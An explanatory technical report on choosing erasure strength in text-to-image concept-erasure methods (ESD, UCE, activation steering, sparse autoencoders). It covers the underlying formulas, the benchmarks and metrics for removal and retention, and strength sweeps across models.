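# Choosing the strength of concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models, and how adaptive attacks undermine the choice

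## What is concept erasure, and what does its strength setting control?

Concept erasure edits or steers a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, called the target concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a trademarked cartoon character. Researchers judge an erasure partly by whether the target is gone and partly by retention, meaning how well the model still generates everything else. If erasing horses also makes the model's images of donkeys worse, the edit has done collateral damage to a neighbour concept, one that is close to the target and should have been preserved.

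Nearly every erasure method has one or more numbers, called the erasure strength, that set how strongly it suppresses the target concept. The strength needs to be high enough that the target stops appearing, but not so high that other images get worse. These numbers act on different parts of the generator in different methods, so it helps to know the parts first.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

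A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Developers add random noise to real images and train a neural network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats, often for about 50 steps, until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much erasure research, does this on a small grid of numbers. One network compresses images into such grids, and another turns the denoised grid back into pixels.

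The prompt comes in through a text encoder, a separate language network that turns each word or word-piece into a vector called an embedding. The noise predictor uses these embeddings in layers called cross-attention. Write $c$ for one embedding. Two matrices turn it into a key, $k = W_k c$, and a value, $v = W_v c$, while each patch of the half-finished image supplies a query $q$. Stack these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the layer computes

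$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. Roughly, the key settles where in the picture a word takes effect and the value settles what it adds there. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, point out that cross-attention is the only place where text enters the network, which explains why so many erasure methods work on it. It is not a small target. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, count 19 million key and value parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

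The last ingredient, classifier-free guidance, amplifies the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with and without conditioning information (in their case a class label such as a dog breed) by dropping the label at random during training. At generation time the network runs both ways, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

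$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ now stands for the whole prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. The difference in parentheses is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it strengthens the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so $\alpha = 1 + w$. In their experiments, a higher scale improved individual images but reduced variety. A negative scale would push the image away from the prompt, and one of the first erasure methods uses this effect.

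### Why edit a finished model?

An alternative to concept erasure is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, filtering explicit images out of a dataset of five billion and using 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared the results on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0. Users also reported that the filtering had hurt image quality. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) notes that removing one kind of unwanted content from the training data can also expose another.

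Output filters cost much less, and the first Stable Diffusion came with one. But its code and weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) were public, so anyone could switch the filter off. Users of an open model can also switch off methods that steer generation at run time. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen every prompt and picture, but once it publishes the weights, it controls only the changes it has already made to them. Erasure appeals to developers of open models because the edit is part of the weights they publish. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent such an edit even with full access to the parameters, but later attacks have cast serious doubt on that claim. Developers still use erasure. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) cites FLUX.2, a recent image generator, as a frontier release that already reflects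 the technique.

### Fine-tuning against negative guidance

The 2023 method is called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Its starting point is a new distribution over images in which a picture becomes less likely the more it looks like the target $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original, frozen model is $\theta^*$, the edited copy is $\theta$, and the exponent $\eta$ is the erasure strength. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c \mid x)$ in terms of $P(x \mid c)$ and $P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, the gradient of a log-probability, so taking logs and gradients turns the ratio into a target for the noise prediction:

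$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

This is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ replaced by $-\eta$. Training needs no pictures. The edited copy generates a partly denoised image from the target's name, and the frozen model predicts the noise in that image once with the name and once without. The formula combines these two predictions, and training moves the copy's own prediction, given the name, toward the result. The loss is the average squared distance between the copy's prediction and that result, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives it in full.

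At $\eta = -1$, the training target equals the original prompted prediction, so nothing changes. At 0, the concept's name has the same effect as an empty prompt. At 1, the 2023 paper's default, the name shifts the prediction as far from the empty-prompt prediction as it did before erasure, but in the opposite direction.

Guidance then multiplies the push, so a small change in $\eta$ has a larger effect on the image. If training hit its target exactly and left the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, a user generating at scale $\alpha$ would get $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)$ minus $\alpha\eta$ times the original pull toward the concept. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the scale Gandikota and colleagues used for their image-quality tests, the push away from the concept would be 7.5 times the original pull with $\eta = 1$ and 22.5 times with $\eta = 3$.

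Training never hits its target exactly, though, so the number of training steps is a second strength setting. The original recipe ran 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD for 200 steps at ten times that rate, also with $\eta = 1$, so the two edits differ despite having the same guidance strength.

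The effect of erasure also depends on which layers are changed. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the target, which suits an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, which suits nudity. Other fine-tuning methods do not use $\eta$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Concept Ablation as aligning the target with a broader category, called an anchor. Its strength depends on the training length (100 steps per concept in the continual-erasure experiments) and on the weight of a term that protects the model's existing output.

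The idea has since been extended from diffusion models to autoregressive generators, which build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. Shakibania and colleagues apply the same formula, including $\eta$, to the scores the model assigns to each possible next token.

### Closed-form edits

A second family does no gradient training at all. The key and value projections are plain matrices, so an editor can write down what they should output and solve for new ones. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) takes a list $E$ of target embeddings $c_i$, each with a destination $c_i^*$, and a list $P$ of embeddings $c_j$ to preserve. For an artist the destination might be the word "art"; for nudity it is the empty prompt. With $W^o$ the original matrix and $W$ the new one, the weighted version of the problem is

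$$\min_W\; a\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - W^o c_i^*\rVert^2 + p\sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^o c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W^o\rVert^2$$

The first sum moves each target to its destination, the second keeps the preserved concepts in place, and the third keeps the whole matrix close to its starting value. The weights $a$, $p$ and $\lambda$ set the erasure strength, and only their ratios matter, since doubling all three leaves the best $W$ unchanged. The original paper printed the first two sums without weights. Novello and Tonello put explicit weights on the last two, and practical set-ups add an erase scale. The continual-erasure experiments used $a = 1$, $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ for UCE. For its successor, RECE, they set both $p$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1, which gives the preserved concepts a tenth of the weight they had in UCE.

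The solution takes one step and, according to Gandikota and colleagues, under a minute:

$$W = W^o\Big(a\sum_E c_i^* c_i^\top + p\sum_P c_j c_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)\Big(a\sum_E c_i c_i^\top + p\sum_P c_j c_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

A stripped-down case shows how the weights work. Take one target $c$ of length one and an empty preserve list. The formula then gives

$$Wc = W^o\,\frac{a\,c^* + \lambda\,c}{a + \lambda}$$

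With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target moves two thirds of the way to its destination and keeps a third of its old meaning. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it moves 91% of the way. Longer embeddings move further at the same weights. The edit also shifts a neighbour $d$ that overlaps the target, even if nobody listed it for erasure. If $c \cdot d = 0.6$, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the neighbour's output shifts by $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$ of the same displacement. This is how erasing "horse" can spoil "donkey", and why there is a preserve term. The more the two embeddings overlap, the more the erase and preserve terms conflict.

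Later methods keep the same algebra and add settings. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, which restricts the update to the layers and attention heads most responsible for the target concept. RECE alternates the edit with a search for an embedding that still evokes the target, so the strength also depends on the number of rounds. Novello and Tonello add a penalty that drives most cross-attention weights to zero, and zeroing more weights makes the erasure stronger.

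Their reason was that ordinary closed-form edits work less well on bigger models. After UCE erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, a CLIP-based classifier (CLIP scores how well images match text) still recognised his style in 86% of the images, down from 100%. Their method reduced that to 72%. But it also cut recognition of Picasso, who was not an erasure target, from 100% to 58%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the method as the best trade-off.

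### Projection and steering

The third family changes the signals passing through the network, called activations. Let $h$ be an activation vector, for example the cross-attention output at one image patch, and let $s$ be a vector of length one that points toward the target concept. To find $s$, Gaintseva and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, average the cross-attention outputs over the image, and subtract one average from the other. They do this separately for each layer and, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, for each denoising step. The edit is

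$$h' = h - \beta\,(h \cdot s)\,s$$

The dot product $h \cdot s$ measures how much of the concept the patch contains, and the edit subtracts $\beta$ times that amount.

Take $h = (3, 4)$ and $s = (1, 0)$, so that the first coordinate carries the concept and $h \cdot s = 3$.

| $\beta$ | $h'$ | Concept component | Length of $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 4) | 1.5 | 4.27 |
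| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | −3 | 5 |

The second coordinate, which represents everything unrelated to the concept, stays at 4 for every $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the component along $s$ is zero. At $\beta = 2$ it has its original size but the opposite sign, so the result is the mirror image of the original vector.

*CASteer* uses $\beta = 2$, a reflection, for all its erasure experiments instead of $\beta = 1$, a projection. It argues that a reflection keeps the vector's length while a projection shortens it, as the last column shows. In its tests, values below 2 suppressed the target less. On two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and SANA, values above 2 suppressed it more while general quality stayed high.

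A year later, an overlapping team gave the same number another name. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls $\beta = 1$ erasure and $\beta = 2$ switching. They prove that, for activations with zero mean and unit covariance, $\beta = 1$ is the smallest change that removes every linear trace of the concept. At $\beta = 2$ the trace is as strong as before, but its sign is reversed. The reversal works in both directions. On Stable Diffusion XL, a steering vector meant to turn horses into motorcycles did so, but it also turned motorcycles into horses. On motorcycle prompts, the CLIP score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9, while the score for "horse" rose from 51.8 to 68.3.

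*CASteer* uses clipping, which applies the edit only where $h \cdot s$ is positive. Without clipping, $\beta = 2$ would turn a patch at $(-3, 4)$ into $(3, 4)$, adding the concept.

Some projection methods remove several directions at once, and the number of directions acts as the strength setting. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, collect the directions among the value vectors that evoke the target concept, subtract the parts that overlap with concepts they want to keep, and project out the remainder.

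These edits can also be made in the weights. If the layer that produces $h$ ends in a plain matrix multiplication, an editor can multiply that matrix by $I - \beta s s^\top$ once and publish the result. This doesn't work with clipping, because a single matrix cannot treat positive and negative components differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small add-on network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a brick texture or a butterfly. To erase a concept, Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, score each feature by its share of total activation on images with the target minus its share on images without it. During generation, they multiply the strengths of the top-scoring features by a negative number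 before rebuilding the vector.

The method has two strength settings. A threshold $\tau_c$ on the scores decides how many features to suppress, and a multiplier $\gamma_c$ decides how hard. For a selected feature with strength $f_i$, the edit is

$$f_i \rightarrow \gamma_c\,\mu_i\,f_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength on images of the target. The edit applies only when $f_i$ exceeds the feature's average over a mixed set of images, so stray activity does not trigger it. For all 50 artistic styles in their benchmark, Cywiński and Deja got by with one pair of values, a threshold at the 99.999th percentile of scores and a multiplier of −1. For objects they had to tune both numbers one object at a time, selecting 1.9 features per object on average.

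Changing so few features removes a concept cleanly only if other concepts don't use those features. Autoencoders are trained to rebuild activations from as few features as possible, which encourages concepts to share them. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that when SAeUron removed dogs in cartoon style, flowers in cartoon style got worse too. They retrain the autoencoder to keep concepts apart. The autoencoder is also an add-on that anyone with the model files can detach, so the problem of open weights returns.

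### Comparing the scales

The settings use different scales, but each has a value at which the edit does nothing and another at which it cancels the target's contribution.

| Method | Setting | No edit | Contribution cancelled | Value in published use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | $\eta$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| UCE | erase weight $a$, relative to $p$ and $\lambda$ | 0 | approached as $a$ grows | 1, with $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ |
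| Steering | $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | $\gamma_c$ (ignoring the factor $\mu_i$) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Except in UCE, the published strengths are well above what is needed to cancel the target's contribution, so they reverse it. UCE cannot overshoot because it replaces the target with something else. The other methods probably go past cancellation because no single direction or small set of features captures a whole concept, so cancelling the part a method can find leaves some of the concept behind.

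None of these formulas determines how strong the erasure should be. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at $\eta = 1$, they removed 83% of cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$ they removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%. They concluded that the right $\eta$ depends on the application. It also depends on which measures of removal and damage one trusts, and on who is trying to get the target back. Someone with the weights can search for an input that makes the edited model generate the target again, so a value that works against ordinary users typing prompts may fail against this kind of attack.

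## How are removal and damage measured?

To choose a strength, a developer runs the same method at several strengths and scores each edited model for erasure and for retention. Plotting one score against the other gives the trade-off curve. Neither score is much use alone. For example, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasure or Erosion?* that a model that produced only black images would pass every erasure test.

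Researchers have not agreed on how to measure removal or damage. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) found in *eval-unlearn* that methods had been tested with different datasets, metrics and settings, and they built a software library that evaluates twelve methods on the same nine measures.

### Detecting the target

Most erasure scores are the share of the edited model's images in which a recognition program still detects the target. The images are generated from a list of prompts. For nudity, the program is usually NudeNet, which gives a probability for each item on a list of body parts. Gandikota and colleagues ran it on images generated from the I2P prompts, and many later papers did the same.

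A total count can hide which body parts were detected. In tests on an autoregressive model in *ScaleErasure* (2026), 485 of the unedited model's 1,042 detections were armpits. UCE cut the total by 38%, to 646, but detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303. A total that includes feet and bellies, like the one in *ScaleErasure*, can also count the loss of non-target anatomy as success. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this loss as a side effect and finds it worst in SalUn, a fine-tuning method that appears to link the whole human body with nudity.

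The score also depends on the minimum confidence at which a NudeNet detection counts. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a cut-off of 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for the newer FLUX.1, in each case to match an earlier paper. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower values gave too many false alarms. With NudeNet at 0.45, *VisualErase* (2026) reports success rates of 19.5% and 30.5% for two attacks on its own method. Under a stricter rule that required recognisable anatomy, both rates were zero. The stricter rule makes the method look better, and it missed four of 19 real cases in a check set, but many of NudeNet's detections do seem to have been false. A manual review of 1,800 detected items in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found missed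 detections by NudeNet as well as false ones.

To check whether an object or style has been removed, researchers use an image classifier or CLIP. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives CLIP two texts, one describing the target and one unrelated, and counts the target as present if the image matches the first better. The result depends on the choice of second text, and CLIP can be badly wrong about individual concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), CLIP recognised a seal in 53% of images before "seal" was erased, and in 68% of ESD's images and 74% of UCE's afterwards. Some papers instead report the raw CLIP score for the target's name, where a lower score means better erasure.

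Attack success rate (ASR) has more than one definition. In this report, it means the share of attempts in which the target appears. For objects, *FlowErase-RL* defines it as a classifier's accuracy after erasure divided by its accuracy before. If a classifier found the target in 50% of images before the edit and 10% after, the ASR would be 10% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Mansi and colleagues use the term both for prompts that an attack has optimised and for ordinary I2P prompts, which involve no attacker.

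### Prompts that leave out the name

An erasure score also depends on the test prompts. Early papers mostly used short prompts that contained the target's name, and a method can pass that test by breaking the link between the name and the image. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) shows that a model with "Van Gogh style" erased still painted in that style when asked for a starry night.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests concept erasure on 206 concepts. Its prompts ask for each target by name, with a prefix attached, by synonym, and through short and long descriptions that never name it. Other prompts ask for random concepts and for the five concepts most similar to the target. Each prompt is used to generate 30 images. These are the averages for 79 everyday objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a small trained add-on for each concept.

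| | Target absent, named (%) | Target absent, long description (%) | Random concepts kept (%) | Similar concepts kept (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 42.85 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 34.81 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 34.64 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 43.90 |

MACE is the best of the three when the prompt names the object and UCE the worst. With long descriptions UCE comes first.

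The row for the unedited model matters as much as the others. Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to produce the right celebrity from 92.5% of long descriptions, so a high removal score on those prompts is weak evidence that a method works. One remedy is to screen the prompts first. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps a prompt only if the unedited model produces the concept from five different seeds.

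Weak prompts cause the same problem for unsafe content. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write about 10,000 varied prompts for each of 33 concepts. On its unsafe-content prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the target in 64.7% of images, compared with 33.9% on I2P. UCE barely changed these rates, with 60.3% on the new prompts and 35.6% on I2P. ESD roughly halved both rates, but still produced the target in 34.3% of images on the new prompts.

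### Measuring what survives

The standard retention test uses captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and reports two numbers: the average CLIP score between images and their captions, and FID. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the whole set of generated images with a reference set, usually real photographs. An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) vectors, as *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) sets out:

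$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}\Big)$$

$\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and identical averages and covariances give zero.

*TRIG* (2026) notes that resizing and compressing images changes FID, and that the estimate has a bias that differs from model to model. The larger problem for erasure is that FID is computed without the prompts. Shuffling the images among the captions would not change the score, so a model that draws a convincing dog when asked for a wolf scores only slightly worse.

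Moon and colleagues measured both FID and a metric they call pinpoint-ness. For each target, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP, generated ten images per word, and counted how many showed what the word named. After MACE erased celebrities, FID improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98, while pinpoint-ness fell from 48.2% to 24.1%. They also calculated FID between the edited and original models' images. Averaged over all concepts, this was 4.56 for MACE, while its FID against real photographs changed by only 0.11, so the images had changed without moving much further from photographs.

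*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) identifies a second weakness of ordinary captions: most of what they mention has little to do with the target. Amara and colleagues built their benchmark, EraseBench, around related concepts instead, including lookalikes such as cat and tiger, artists with similar styles, narrower and broader categories, and pairs such as sun and moon. They also included a few unrelated concepts for comparison, but did not compute FID. One method they tested was Receler, which adds small trained eraser layers after the cross-attention layers. After Receler erased "cat", CLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to 27% on tigers and from 94% to 12% on lynxes. A retention test using only houses and hot air balloons would have missed this damage, because CLIP still recognised every image of them.

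Accuracy on neighbours can also miss damage to image quality, because a distorted tiger can still count as a tiger. UCE preserved neighbours best in EraseBench, with 82.7% accuracy on lookalike objects against 85.0% for the unedited model. But when Amara and colleagues showed 11 people pairs of images of concepts that had not been erased, the participants preferred the original model's images to UCE's for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

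Damage can also reach prompts far from the target. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, then asked for harmless scenes that combine several things, such as a green banana and a brown dog. ADV, a method built on adversarial training, removed nudity from the images for all 200 test prompts. Its FID was 18.48, close to the unedited model's 17.87, and it drew single objects as reliably as before. But its score fell by 52% for attaching colours to the right objects, by 55% for spatial relations in two dimensions, and by 50% for counting. They also rewrote the nudity prompts without the nudity and used a question-answering model to check the new images against the text, and ADV's score on this test fell by 64.5%.

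They describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but it fits the methods at the extremes better than those in between. ACE, another fine-tuning method, removed nudity from 99.5% of the prompts without changing the average composition score. RACE removed it from only 84.5%, and its composition score fell by 15%. Some of the percentage changes are also measured from very low scores. On one of the two composition benchmarks, the unedited model put objects in the right position only 3.3% of the time, so a 38% fall there may reflect a difference of only a few images.

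Two further tests measure damage to the rest of an image when the prompt names the erased concept. Moon and colleagues check whether the other parts of the scene survive. Receler, which removed concepts best in their comparison, did worst on this test. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adjectives can be applied to the wrong object. After "couch" was erased, for example, a prompt for a large couch and a donut could produce a large donut.

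### One seed or many

A number called the seed determines the noise from which each image starts. Many tests use one fixed seed per prompt. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, generated a single image for each I2P prompt, with the seed listed in the dataset. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team as the composition study, examined what a single seed misses. The team generated one image for each of 200 nudity prompts with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 more per prompt with different seeds, which added 4,000 images per method. The detector Open-NSFW2 scored every image, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

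ESD's failure rate was similar on the fixed seed (28 of 200 images, 14.0%) and on the other seeds (510 of 4,000, 12.75%). But among the prompts that ESD passed on the fixed seed, 7% of images from other seeds contained nudity. These were roughly 240 images from prompts that would have looked clean in a one-seed test. The figure was 25% for UCE and 55% for Forget-Me-Not, a fine-tuning method that had hardly erased anything. Concentrating ESD's training on the noise that still produced the target reduced its failures from 510 to 201.

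So a single seed gives a fair average, if a noisy one, but says little about whether any one prompt is safe. The noise is easy to estimate. With a true failure rate $p$ and $n$ independent images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ESD's 14% on 200 images, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 19%. A three-point difference between neighbouring strengths is therefore too small to distinguish them. Even with no failures in 200 images, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. With no failures in 20 images of one prompt, it could be as high as about 14%.

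### How the measure moves the best setting

Different erasure tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders, even within one laboratory. *Erasure or Erosion?* reports that UCE removed nudity more often than MACE on I2P prompts (93.5% against 89.5%). *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* used the same base model but different prompts, and on its fixed-seed test UCE failed more often than MACE (71 images against 61).

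The same thing happens between two settings of one method. The composition study included two versions of ResAlign, one favouring image quality and one favouring safety. Both removed nudity from 100% of the I2P prompts, and their FIDs were nearly identical, at 18.49 and 18.66. But on the rewritten, harmless prompts, the quality version lost 11% of the original score and the safety version lost 41%. The I2P test could not show whether that extra loss came with stronger removal, because both versions had already reached its maximum.

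Each pair of erasure and retention measures therefore gives a different trade-off curve for the same set of edited models. A retention measure that barely changes with strength, as is often true of FID, makes strong settings look harmless and so favors a higher strength. If the erasure test is easy, it reaches 100% at a low strength, and any further increase looks pointless.

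## What happens to the images as the strength rises, and does it differ by concept?

In a strength sweep, which runs one method at a series of settings, some scores decline gradually, some level off, and some hold steady and then drop sharply. A single experiment can show all three patterns because the same setting affects the target concept and its neighbours differently.

### Erasure levels off before the damage does

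In the *MidSteer* study, Gaintseva and colleagues erased Snoopy, horses and chihuahuas from Stable Diffusion XL, one at a time, at seven values of $\beta$ between 1 and 5. At each value they generated images of the target and five other concepts, and used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the concept in the prompt. These are the scores for *CASteer*, the team's earlier steering method, with each target followed by one of its neighbours.

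| $\beta$ | Snoopy (target) | Mickey Mouse | Horse (target) | Cow | Chihuahua (target) | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.3 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 55.8 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 71.9 | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| 1.5 | 49.9 | 67.9 | 49.8 | 71.2 | 48.5 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 65.2 | 48.3 | 69.2 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| 2.5 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 58.8 | 47.8 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 49.7 |
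| 4 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 45.9 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 48.9 |

A CLIP score of about 50 means the concept is gone, because even unrelated pictures score about that high. The unedited model's motorcycles, for example, scored 51.8 for "horse". All three targets fall to that level by $\beta = 1.5$ and stay there, so higher settings gain almost nothing.

Related concepts degrade as the strength $\beta$ rises, but at different points. Mickey Mouse degrades steadily, with the FID between the steered and unsteered models' images rising from 54.9 at $\beta = 1$ to 71.8 at 1.5 and 195.3 at 5. When horses are erased, cows largely keep their score until $\beta = 2$, then lose 14.5 points by $\beta = 3$, while their FID jumps from 79.8 to 211.1. Motorcycles, which have little in common with horses, score the same at every strength. Dogs degrade earliest when chihuahuas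 are erased, mostly between 1.5 and 2. *CASteer*'s usual setting of 2 is therefore fairly safe when erasing horses but badly damages dogs when erasing chihuahuas.

*MidSteer*'s own erasure, which coincides with an older closed-form method called LEACE, does less damage. It accounts for the mean and covariance of the model's real activations before projecting. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.5 cut Snoopy's score from 56.7 to 51.2, much as in *CASteer*, but raised Mickey's FID only from 35.7 to 42.3. Cows' score still fell sharply, but at a higher strength, from 70.7 at $\beta = 3$ to 64.5 at 4 and 56.4 at 5. The range of $\beta$ in which horses are gone and cows survive widened from roughly 1.5–2 to roughly 1.5–3.

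### Sweeps on other methods and models

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) refined the same kind of steering by removing part of what the target's direction shares with concepts they wanted to keep. When they raised $\beta$ from 1.5 to 4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP's recognition of erased cartoon characters fell from 29.5% to 7.9%, and of erased painting styles from 38.2% to 1.7%. Accuracy fell more for retained styles, from 99.0% to 93.3%, than for retained characters, from 99.3% to 98.1%.

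Nudity followed a different course. The unedited model produced 612 detections of exposed body parts on I2P. Wu and colleagues counted 13 at their default of $\beta = 2$, 4 at $\beta = 3$ and 16 at $\beta = 4$. Counts this small are noisy, and one image can contribute several detections, so the difference between 13 and 16 means little. Still, the sweep shows no benefit from raising $\beta$ from 3 to 4, and the damage to other images kept growing.

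Flow transformers, the architecture of newer generators such as FLUX.1, have no separate cross-attention layers to steer. They keep text and image as two streams that attend to each other. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) subtracts a concept direction, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, from the text stream. On FLUX.1 [schnell], a version that generates images in four steps, Snoopy's CLIP score (on a different scale from *MidSteer*'s) fell from 28.0 unedited to 23.4 at $\gamma = 10$, 18.7 at 20 and 16.7 at 25. Mickey's score stayed within a quarter of a point of its starting value up to 20, then fell by about 0.6 at 25.

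The decline is gradual, with no plateau, but the sweep stops while Snoopy's score is still falling, so it does not show how low the score would go. The result at the lowest strength, $\gamma = 0$, is also misleading. Snoopy scored 26.5 there rather than 28.0, probably because *SHIFT* also moves a summary embedding of the whole prompt, at a strength that the sweep did not change.

A second version of *SHIFT* multiplies the steering by the similarity between the prompt and the target, so that unrelated prompts are steered little. That factor is small, so $\gamma$ has to be much larger to compensate. On I2P, the version without the factor left 112 nudity detections at $\gamma = 25$, and the version with it left 124 at $\gamma = 225$, a similar result at nine times the setting.

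Shakibania and colleagues applied ESD's $\eta$ to autoregressive generators and tested a range of values on three of them. The table gives the share of images from a benchmark of risky prompts in which a detector found nudity, and the FID on ordinary prompts.

| Model | $\eta$ | Nudity detected (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | unedited | 45.8 | 14.2 |
| | 1 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| | 2 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
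| | 3 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| | 4 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Emu3-Gen | unedited | 45.9 | 12.1 |
| | 1 | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| | 1.25 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| | 1.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| | 2 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Janus-Pro | unedited | 62.1 | 12.4 |
| | 1 | 33.5 | 12.6 |
| | 8 | 19.9 | 13.8 |
| | 10 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| | 12 | 20.4 | 13.1 |

On Liquid and Emu3-Gen, most of the erasure happens at the lowest setting tried. At $\eta = 2$, Emu3-Gen's FID has more than doubled, while Liquid's has risen by about one point. Janus-Pro's FID hardly changes even at $\eta = 12$, but a fifth of its images still contain nudity. On Stable Diffusion, ESD at $\eta = 10$ reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by a third. A value of $\eta$ that suits one model is therefore a poor guide for another, even when the formula is the same.

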